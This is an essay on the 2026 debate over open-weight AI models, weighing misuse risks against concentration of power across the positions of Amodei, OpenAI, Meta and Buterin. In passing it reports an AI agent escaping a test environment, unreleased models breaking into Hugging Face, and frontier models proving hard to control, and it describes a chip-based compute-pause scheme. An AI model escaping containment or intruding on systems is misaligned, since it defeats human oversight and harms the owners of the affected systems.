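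Some advocates of open weights give the example of an attacker who uses AI to trick an employee into giving away a password. The attacker asks a model for a persuasive email, and the model has no way of knowing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can therefore do more to stop the attack than the model's refusals. For biological weapons, these advocates recommend controls on dangerous materials and equipment, which also stop attackers who don't use AI. They argue that restricting models would leave many products dependent on the same few systems, so that attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them. It could also leave society poorly prepared if someone leaked the weights.

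Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks such as concentration of power, mass surveillance and authoritarianism become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. They also say that the systemic risks are unlikely to be existential, so their ranking probably reflects likelihood more than severity. On this reading, human extinction would be worse than concentrated power, but concentrated power deserves more attention because it is much more likely. However, they don't compare a pandemic directly with a permanent dictatorship.

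They would also reject the break-even calculation. They argue that there are no comparable past events and no precise model for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a model, whatever the size of the harms, so it does not show which harms they consider more severe.

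They recommend open models more cautiously than their reputation might suggest. They list open releases among the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise policymakers to pursue such measures "cautiously" and be ready to change course. Their support for openness therefore depends much more on a forecast about AI than on a judgement that concentration is the worse harm.

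In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that cyber and biological risks justified extraordinary government powers. They reply that open models are only months behind closed ones, so restricting frontier models gains a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to license models and restrict open weights, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. They compare this with American attempts to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking. The government eventually rolled those restrictions back. They are more tolerant of voluntary testing before release, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

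The safety of a release depends largely on whether anyone builds the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected and that the US government has done little to fix this. A release that would be fairly safe in a country with well-defended hospitals and strict controls on DNA orders could be dangerous in one without them. They reply that restrictions would fail too, perhaps suddenly, if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. That is a good reason to invest in resilience, but a weaker one for publishing a dangerous model before the investment has happened, since even a few months' delay may help.

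### From market share to tyranny

Of these advocates, Howard goes furthest in explaining how concentrated AI could end in domination, while many of the others describe a concentrated market. Hrant Kostanyan, in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use in production through hosted services. Such a concentrated market could make software expensive, but it would lead to tyranny only if the providers' dominance lasted, someone used it to coerce people, and courts, elections and rivals failed to stop them. The 88% share, though high, is not evidence that any of these things would happen.

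Mozilla's history suggests that dominance in software can be temporary. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian recalls that one company tried to "own the front door to the web" and that an open community prevented it. The report also puts open models about four months behind closed ones. Advocates can take this short gap as proof that openness works, but it can also suggest to sceptics that the leading companies are far from entrenched.

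Open weights may also spread power less widely than advocates hope. Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that the open-source movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. A model too large for a home computer could similarly give more freedom to the companies able to run it than to the people who use their products. Scott (2026), a critic on the left, argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the industry's rival camps are heading towards the same future. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all signed the July letter, rent out the computing power that customers need to run large models.

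Howard replies that AI differs from earlier software. Companies can use it to build better AI and so extend a lead, and whoever controls a model that handles most of the world's information could shape what people believe. Konwinski adds that the internet stayed open only because particular people made decisions early enough. Both think it would be too late to act once there was proof of domination.

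This is a reasonable argument, but people who worry about misuse make the same one against publishing weights. Advocates who want to act against concentration before its harm is visible cannot easily insist that harm be demonstrated before a model is restricted. They could instead argue from lock-in and single points of failure, which can occur without a dictatorship. But these harms are much milder, and they could outweigh the risk of a pandemic only if release hardly increased that risk.

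### Who profits from open models

Many signatories of the July letter would make money from the policy they recommend. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia could sell more chips and also gain new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend less on it. Replit builds products on other companies' models and gains when those models get cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

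OpenAI could oppose restrictions on open models without considering centralization the worse harm. Its signature looks like better evidence that it holds that view, because cheap open models could reduce its profits, but Forlini suggests that the company may fear government control over which models companies can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the government had just forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

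In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) admits that academics support open models partly because their research, including his own, depends on them. A Cornell professor, he discloses that Google DeepMind also employs him. He still thinks there are sound arguments for openness, including privacy and a wider variety of models, but he asks who will pay. Volunteers can write software in their spare time, whereas training a large model requires expensive hardware and energy. If the money comes mainly from a few companies or from Chinese industrial policy, only a few people may be able to decide whether new open models appear, even if many can run them.

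Advocates answer that closed laboratories have at least as much to gain from restrictions. In 2024, Mozilla accused companies that cited misuse of having a "clear agenda to stifle competition". In a written statement, its president, Mark Surman, warned the US Senate that restrictive licensing would turn a few dominant companies into AI's gatekeepers. Some supporters of openness have no obvious model or chip to sell. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a more economic case, warning that American rules against open models would favour closed ones at home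 and let other countries lead in open ones.

Commercial interests may explain why the July signatories wrote so much about lock-in and nothing about dictatorship, since their businesses and customers already face lock-in. They could still be right about lock-in, and some may privately fear something worse.

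## Frontier laboratories: whose concentration of power counts

Dario Amodei also considers concentrated power a greater danger than misuse, yet his company, Anthropic, keeps its weights private. He ranked the two dangers in his July 2026 reply to the industry letter. He most fears a foreign government gaining that power, and he thinks open weights make almost no difference to whether it does.

### Amodei's two concerns

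In the statement, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei describes two "nightmare scenarios". His "primary concern" is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, then use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable of these threats, though not the only one. His "secondary concern" is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

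Amodei's wording suggests that he considers entrenchment worse than an attack. He calls the military superiority itself "permanent", whereas in his account of misuse the irreversible step is the release of the weights. His view of AI takeover, which he includes in the secondary concern, is less clear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the previous month, he wrote that misbehaving AI could in extreme cases threaten humanity itself, and it is hard to believe he considers that milder than a dictatorship. "Primary" therefore probably reflects likelihood as well as severity. It may also reflect his readership, since he presents both scenarios as national security concerns and was writing while officials debated Chinese models.

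Amodei doesn't think fear of concentrated power favours open weights, because a government can use a model without publishing it. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. That model would exist whether Washington banned Chinese open models or welcomed them. In the terms of the break-even calculation, Δc is close to zero for a Chinese release, so the severity of dictatorship hardly affects the result. The decision then depends on misuse, the secondary concern. Amodei thinks banning American businesses from using the models wouldn't reduce misuse either, because the ban would restrict legitimate businesses, which are unlikely to be terrorists.

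Releases by American companies are different, and the July statement doesn't discuss them separately. If an American laboratory published its strongest model, the Chinese army could download it and skip the cost of training one. The army would still need chips to run it, but it would gain more than it could through distillation. For someone with Amodei's primary concern, Δc could then be negative, and fear of centralization would be a reason to keep the best American weights private.

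Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) explains why the company worries so much about China. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people sometimes refuse, but powerful AI could replace them. China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety work, so a comfortable American lead would reduce the other risks too.

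The paper partly supports Amodei's claim that open weights are irrelevant to his main fear, since it says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. But it also warns that Beijing could make up for weaker models by getting the rest of the world to adopt cheap, subsidised Chinese AI. Publishing weights is one way to win users abroad, so "irrelevant" is too strong even on Anthropic's own account of the competition.

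### Chips, distillation and testing

Amodei proposes three measures, which address his two concerns as follows:

| Measure | Authoritarian power | Misuse and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China | Limits how powerful Chinese models can become | Leaves fewer strong models beyond the reach of US law |
| Act against large-scale distillation | Stops Chinese developers from getting round the chip limits | Amodei claims no direct benefit |
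| Test all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed | Little direct effect | Could reveal cyber, biological and alignment dangers before release |

Chip controls are the main source of the American advantage over China in AI. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter controls and less distillation.

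Such a lead would also concentrate power. In his June essay, Amodei compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If a gap in AI matters that much, people in the leading country also have reason to worry about who controls the technology there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chip controls lower the probability of entrenched foreign rule by 3 percentage points and raise the probability of entrenched rule by an American government or company by 1 point. The controls then reduce expected harm for anyone who thinks foreign rule would be more than a third as bad as domestic rule. If the two numbers were swapped, foreign rule would have to be more than three times as bad as domestic rule for the controls to reduce expected harm. The case for the controls therefore depends on how well American institutions would restrain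 whoever holds the lead.

Of the three measures, only mandatory testing determines whether a particular model can be released. In June, Amodei proposed that independent testers check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Concentrated power isn't on the list, so a model could pass every test and still give its owner a huge advantage over everyone else. The proposal fits Amodei's ranking only if other laws deal with concentrated power.

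### Democracies and AI companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses" in a data centre and asked who might use it to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with competitive AI second, other autocracies with large data centres third and AI companies fourth. He chose these actors for their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. These criteria bear more on how likely an actor is to seize power than on how bad its rule would be.

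He would let democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people entirely illegitimate, and is open to a constitutional amendment to strengthen civil liberties. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies may need them against an invader, but he worries that a handful of people could command a drone army without needing any soldiers to agree. He would allow much more abroad, including intelligence services using AI to weaken autocracies from within.

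He calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" and admits that this is awkward to write as the head of one. In June he went further, recalling that the East India Company had taken on some of the powers of a state. He concluded that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

The July statement mentions none of this. Even if all three of its measures succeeded, an American president or an AI company could still have unchecked power, so someone who read only that statement could reasonably conclude that Amodei worries about concentrated power only when foreigners have it.

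Critics had already objected to Amodei's priorities. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it curious that Amodei ranked AI companies fourth, behind even the smaller autocracies. He also thought the United States was the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others, and suspected that Amodei could not say everything he thought about the government. Another critic, in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, pointed out that Amodei expects AI-enabled repression in China to hurt the Chinese people most, and found this a strange reason to help the American government develop weapons.

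The best defence of the July statement is that Amodei was answering a narrower question. People had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban Chinese open models, so he addressed that and referred to the January essay for the rest. A month before the statement, he had proposed detailed limits on state power. Courts or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and the government could not use such weapons against Americans or buy their personal data in bulk for analysis. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own, which would spread access to AI without publishing any weights.

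Anthropic also seems concerned about its own government's power, not only foreign power. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

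This largely answers the charge that Amodei ignores power at home, but leaves open whether his safeguards would be strong enough. Chip controls already exist, but most of his proposed limits on the state need new laws, and he complains that Congress moves far too slowly for AI. His main example of a check on companies is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic itself set up and that is meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic has also sold AI to the government under a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and The Decoder warns that the company's products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

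In August, Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve with the resources that go into them (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He thinks open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He would rather restrain the leading companies through courts and regulation, while leaving room for open models.

Amodei has a point about chips, but many more companies can afford to run a large model than to train one, so a customer who dislikes one provider of Kimi K3 can move to another. *All Watched Over*, by a safety researcher, accepts that larger systems will be more powerful but denies that this settles who controls them. It rejects the view that the "good guys" must win and take charge, whether they are a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or a well-behaved AI. Amodei also wants checks on whoever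 leads. He and the researcher disagree mainly about whether those checks would work without wide access to the models, which is a question about institutions more than about whether tyranny is worse than terrorism.

### OpenAI's changing position

Much earlier, in its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Someone can hold both views, but the Charter doesn't explain what to do when they conflict.

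For several years, caution about misuse and commercial interest both favoured keeping weights private. OpenAI delayed the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing misuse, and kept the weights of its later flagship models private. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's open model R1 had drawn worldwide attention, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. It wanted to help smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford proprietary models, and to have people around the world build on American technology shaped by democratic values. The second reason is close to Amodei's fear of Chinese leadership in AI, but OpenAI used it to support publishing weights.

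Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to estimate the worst an attacker could do with the larger model by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models, so the researchers concluded that the release would add little danger.

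That is an estimate of Δm, and because it was so small, the decision reveals little about which harm OpenAI considers worse. If many companies use this method, each can find that its model adds only a little risk compared with the best open model so far, even as these small increases add up to a large one.

OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter after initially staying off it, Axios reported. It has been more careful with its strongest models. In September it said that its new model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Signing the letter and restricting Astra are compatible if OpenAI thinks the danger depends on how capable a model is. But OpenAI expects open models to approach today's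 frontier and become widely available, so such restrictions give defenders time but cannot keep the abilities scarce for ever.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control ...". This clearly ranks keeping human control above the benefits of superintelligence, but it does not address terrorists or dictators.

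"Humanity's control" is also ambiguous, since a superintelligent system directed by a few executives or officials would be under human control even if most people had no control over it. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but Constantin notes that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Their limits would restrict how capable the best models become, but would not by themselves widen access to those models.

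### Google and Meta

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its strongest models, sold as Gemini, closed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described the problem as keeping bad actors away from powerful systems while letting everyone else use them. Google also signed the July letter after first abstaining. Like OpenAI, it can support open weights in general while withholding those of its best models, because Microsoft and the other signatories ask developers for no commitment.

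Meta once went much further. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. On misuse, he thought that if many institutions had strong AI, large and well-resourced ones could use it to hold back smaller bad actors.

Zuckerberg considered the same foreign threat as Amodei and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought closed models would not keep American AI from China, because Chinese spies could steal weights that fit on a small drive. Models have grown since 2024, but even K3's weights would fit on an ordinary portable drive. He also thought closing models would mainly deny the technology to universities, start-ups and allies, and might cause the United States to lose its lead. He and Amodei could agree completely about how bad Chinese domination would be and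 still differ on policy, because Zuckerberg expected secrecy to fail, while Amodei thinks security and scarce chips can preserve an advantage.

A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg was more guarded. He still criticised directing superintelligence centrally and wanted to put it in individuals' hands, but he warned of new safety risks and said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. A company can give people a personal assistant without giving them its weights, so his later position keeps the language of decentralization but lets Meta control the model. The change probably reflects a higher estimate of the risks, a different business plan or both, and neither would require him to have changed his mind about which harm is worse.

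### Commercial interests

All four companies' positions suit their businesses. Amodei's measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and protect its models from copying. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect 29 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI risks little by supporting open weights while it keeps its best models private. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Brockman has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Google's cloud business can profit from open models. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue.

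Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of what it fears than its statements are. Anthropic, for example, refused to relax its limits for the Defense Department. Its support for mandatory testing is weaker evidence, since the tests would delay its competitors' products as well as its own. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. These decisions suggest that both companies take some dangers seriously, but only Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department involved concentrated power. Investors can also disagree with the companies they fund. Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes as Anthropic's largest investor, signed the letter that Anthropic did not.

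### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

In November 2026 some people at the laboratories were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for use inside the companies, a more restrictive policy than selling access to closed models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. If the companies kept future models internal, outsiders might still benefit through separate products for business, science or mathematics.

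To some extent this already happens for ordinary reasons. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell.

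Keeping a model for internal use makes misuse harder because criminals cannot download it or open an account, and would have to steal the weights or recruit an employee. But it also widens the gap between the companies and everyone else. Staff can use the model to develop products, find security flaws and build its successor, while customers, academics and perhaps officials know little about what it can do. If the companies sold access to a closed model, outsiders could at least test it and use it to compete in other industries.

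Supporters of internal use must therefore accept more concentrated power in return for less misuse. They may think a mass-casualty attack would be worse than domination by a company, or they may trust their employer not to dominate anyone. But Mills found researchers and employees who feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Such executives would be poor guardians of a model that nobody outside the company could examine.

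Models kept for internal use can also be dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He also delayed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The waiting period slows one way a company could use a private model to extend its lead, though two weeks is short even for this industry.

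Some of the insiders Mills describes want companies to stop training new models. This would avoid the choice between releasing a dangerous model and keeping it for a few people, but only if every laboratory stopped. A company that stopped alone would leave the strongest models to its competitors, and the competitor that most worries Amodei is the Chinese state.

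## Defensive-accelerationist writers: changing the trade-off

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, doesn't want any company or government to hold the lead that frontier laboratories are competing for. He also thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so he can't simply recommend giving every model to everybody. He proposes defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in the hope that enough protective technology would let a society give many people powerful tools without suffering many more attacks.

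Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that profit-maximizing companies won't automatically find the best direction. His name for this view, d/acc, echoes e/acc (effective accelerationism), a movement whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential", which here means favouring some technologies over others.

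### The argument for concentrating power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the main difficulty for d/acc in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day someone may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In one of his hypothetical examples, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. A few people would use one, and no police force could watch everybody. Bostrom hypothesized that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally.

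The more people have access to a catastrophic weapon, the more likely an attack becomes. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the weapon in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 1% if 100 people have access and about 63% if 10,000 do.

Some people conclude that only concentrated power can keep such a world safe. Bostrom sketched an extreme version, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. He offered it as an illustration and acknowledged that it could be abused.

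In "Balance of power", a December 2025 essay, Buterin accepts that technology may put catastrophic abilities in more hands but rejects the conclusion that power should therefore be concentrated. He wants to spread technology deliberately, so that nobody gets too far ahead, and to build open defences that make dispersed power safer. Suppose that when 100 people have a weapon and there are no defences, the chance of a successful attack is about 1%. If defences stop 99 of every 100 attacks, 10,000 people could have the weapon and the chance would still be about 1%. A government could get the same result without defences by taking the weapon away from 9,900 of them, but it would then have to decide which 100 people kept it.

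Buterin doubts that a central authority would make good decisions of this kind. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), the January follow-up to his 2023 essay, he had already warned that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and given three examples from the Covid pandemic. Governments had funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the outbreak. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures led to a political backlash. The origin of the pandemic is disputed, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that authorities sometimes cause or worsen the disasters they are supposed to prevent.

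### How defence changes the calculation

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four kinds. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, and biological defence includes air filtering, virus tests and vaccines. Cyber defence protects computers against attackers everyone can recognise as attackers. His "info defence" deals with scams and misinformation, where people may disagree about who is attacking whom. One example is Community Notes, which shows corrections on the social network X only when users with different political views find them helpful.

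Buterin's imagined pandemic in 2042 shows how these defences might work together. Sewage monitoring and public data usually reveal outbreaks early. When one gets through, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise the new virus. Filters already remove much of it from indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected. This is enough that each case causes fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak shrinks. The disease could have been five times worse than Covid, but it disappears within two months without any city closing. The instructions for making a vaccine are open, so any modern medical facility can produce it.

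In the break-even calculation, such defences lower Δm, the added risk of a misuse catastrophe. Attackers may still download the model and make the virus, but fewer of their attacks become catastrophes. The earlier invented example had a break-even ratio of 5. If defences prevented four-fifths of the extra catastrophes, Δm would fall from 1 point to 0.2 and the ratio would fall to 1. Someone who thinks entrenchment is twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe would now support the release, without changing their view of how bad either harm is.

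Better defence might also, on its own, make entrenched power less likely. Buterin points to Switzerland, where mountains made invasion hard and helped a country with very little central power survive. Where attacking is easy, he expects general conflict until the strongest take over, or someone who promises protection takes power and never gives it up. If he is right, an engineered pandemic could help a dictator take over. An open model that made such a pandemic more likely could then increase both harms, so people who fear concentrated power would have their own reason to worry about misuse.

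Defences make open release safer, but they could also make it less necessary. If secure phones and private messaging already protected people from a would-be dictator, publishing a model's weights might add little protection, so Δc would also be small.

### How Buterin ranks the harms

Buterin compares the severity of some harms directly, which few people in the dispute do. In 2023 he wrote that even an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would leave parts of civilization intact "to pick up the pieces", whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He also warned that AI could keep a totalitarian regime "locked in" forever. Like Anthropic, he fears that AI could replace the people who sometimes refuse a dictator's orders. Opponents used to be able to regroup far away, but AI surveillance might leave them nowhere to hide and let a board of five people control a country.

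He therefore seems to consider permanent dictatorship worse than an engineered pandemic, because he expects civilization to recover from the pandemic. How he ranks dictatorship against extinction is less clear. He calls extinction "(almost) the worst possible" result of AI going wrong, but doesn't say what would be worse. He also accepts that regulation from above might reduce the risk of extinction, but worries that it would raise the risk of permanent totalitarian rule. He looks for policies that avoid both risks, and doesn't say how much of one he would accept to reduce the other.

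Shortly before he published the 2023 essay, he ran nine small polls on social media, asking people whether they would rather have advanced AI monopolized by one group with a ten-year head start or delayed by ten years for everyone. The possible monopolists were a company, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. His followers don't represent the public, and neither option gave everyone immediate access. The results suggest that most respondents would give up ten years of AI's benefits to avoid a monopoly, but the polls didn't test whether they would accept more terrorism to avoid one.

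The polls led Buterin to suggest that governments might ban research on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, and require developers to open-source the models that remained legal. A given model would then be available to everyone or to no one. A licensing system lets a few approved companies have models too dangerous for everyone else, and Buterin thinks this is why people resist licensing.

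His ideas about legal liability also favour developers who give up control. In 2025 he proposed placing most of the liability for harm on users and some on the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He described this as a "tax" on control, under which people could build things they don't control, but those who kept control would have to use part of it for public purposes. A closed laboratory would bear this liability, while a developer who had published its weights might largely escape it. Buterin concedes that some users couldn't afford to pay for a catastrophe, but he thinks this objection can be overstated because the average customer of an AI developer is large enough to be held liable. One of his remedies is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give hospitals and laboratories a strong reason to secure it. But a poor hospital might be unable to afford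 the security work and go bankrupt if sued.

In these proposals, Buterin usually treats concentrated power as the harm to avoid and wants defences to catch up with the spread of technology. The alternative, asking developers to hold back each dangerous model until the relevant defences were ready, would have left the models with their developers in the meantime.

Buterin doesn't oppose all rules for open models. California's SB-1047, which he discussed in the 2025 essay, would have required safety measures before the release of models that cost more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with the many critics who called the bill a threat to open source, because the threshold would have spared all but the most powerful models. He objected more to its reliance on training cost, since DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expected any government to exempt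 its own army, which he considered the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

Buterin also does not assume that open models will balance one another. He considers "polytheistic AI", a world of many AI systems in which none is far stronger than the rest, unstable, though some opponents of central control favour it. Ethereum's community worked for years to stop any one program from dominating the network, and only that work brought the leading program's share down from above 70% to below 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead much faster than any community could respond. His doubts are a reason to think that Δc may be small for any single release, even for someone who greatly fears concentrated power.

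### The soft pause

Buterin found the objection from AI safety researchers the most compelling response to his 2023 essay. They argued that society could build all of these defences in fifty years, but that superintelligence might arrive in about six. In that case, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous ones.

Buterin replied in 2025 with a plan he would support if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The world would prepare a way to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, and would use it if a system close to superintelligence began taking actions that risked catastrophe. The pause would give people time to build defences, and he thought a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

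Manufacturers would put a secure component into every new industrial AI chip. To keep running, the chip would need new digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the chips would stop. Consumer laptops would be exempt, and the inconvenience of going online each week would discourage anyone from extending the system to them.

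The three bodies would publish one set of signatures that worked on every chip in the world, so they could stop large-scale computing only for everyone at once. They could not keep an American laboratory running while shutting down a Chinese one, or quietly exempt an army. They could also be required to prove that they had published the signatures on a blockchain, a shared public record, so that nobody could pass them secretly to a favoured customer.

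This design removes the power to choose winners but leaves a great deal of power with the signatories. Since all three must sign, a government that controlled one of them could threaten to shut down every data centre that used the chips. Requiring one body to be independent of the military doesn't prevent this, because either of the other two could still refuse to sign. If two signatures were enough, a single body could no longer make the threat, but two could keep the chips running over the third's objections. The scheme also wouldn't cover older chips, or new ones from a factory that left the component out.

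Coinlive reported that one user objected that the plan was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be difficult but thought other kinds of pause would be harder. He argued that a country that wanted to cheat would have to manufacture new hardware, which would take months of preparation, rather than just "flip a few switches". That is a reasonable answer for countries that import their chips, but China already makes some of its own, so inspectors would need access to its factories before the crisis began.

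The soft pause suggests that runaway superintelligence worries Buterin more than either misuse or concentrated power. He usually objects to giving a small group extreme power and hoping it behaves well, but here he would let three organisations stop most of the world's AI. He proposes nothing comparable against terrorists who use open models. This may be partly because he thinks defences can handle terrorists, but he had also said that a hostile superintelligence would be worse than a pandemic.

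Concentration still affects which kind of pause Buterin will accept. In December 2026 he criticised "Plan C", which he described in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander as a plan for laboratories that care about safety to gain a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported his argument that this would centralise decisions about advanced AI and make the laboratories distrust one another. Both Plan C and the soft pause end with a halt, but in Plan C one group is ahead when the halt begins. Buterin preferred wider access to open-weight models, more widely spread defences and split model weights, which presumably means dividing a model among several holders so that none can run it alone. He also favoured international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls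 for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

Buterin had similar objections to American chip controls in 2025. He wrote that export controls rest on the assumption that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and he considered it risky for the United States to race ahead and then force China to accept limits. Amodei makes a version of that assumption when he argues for an American lead. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally, but this requires rival governments to cooperate, and he thinks the world is becoming less cooperative.

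### If defence lags for years

Buterin set his story about a well-defended world in 2042, seventeen years after he wrote it, but allowed that superintelligence might arrive in five years. New software can spread in days, but replacing the ventilation in schools and offices takes years. Suppose that tomorrow a developer finishes a model that would greatly help someone make a pandemic virus, and that good air filters are still ten years away.

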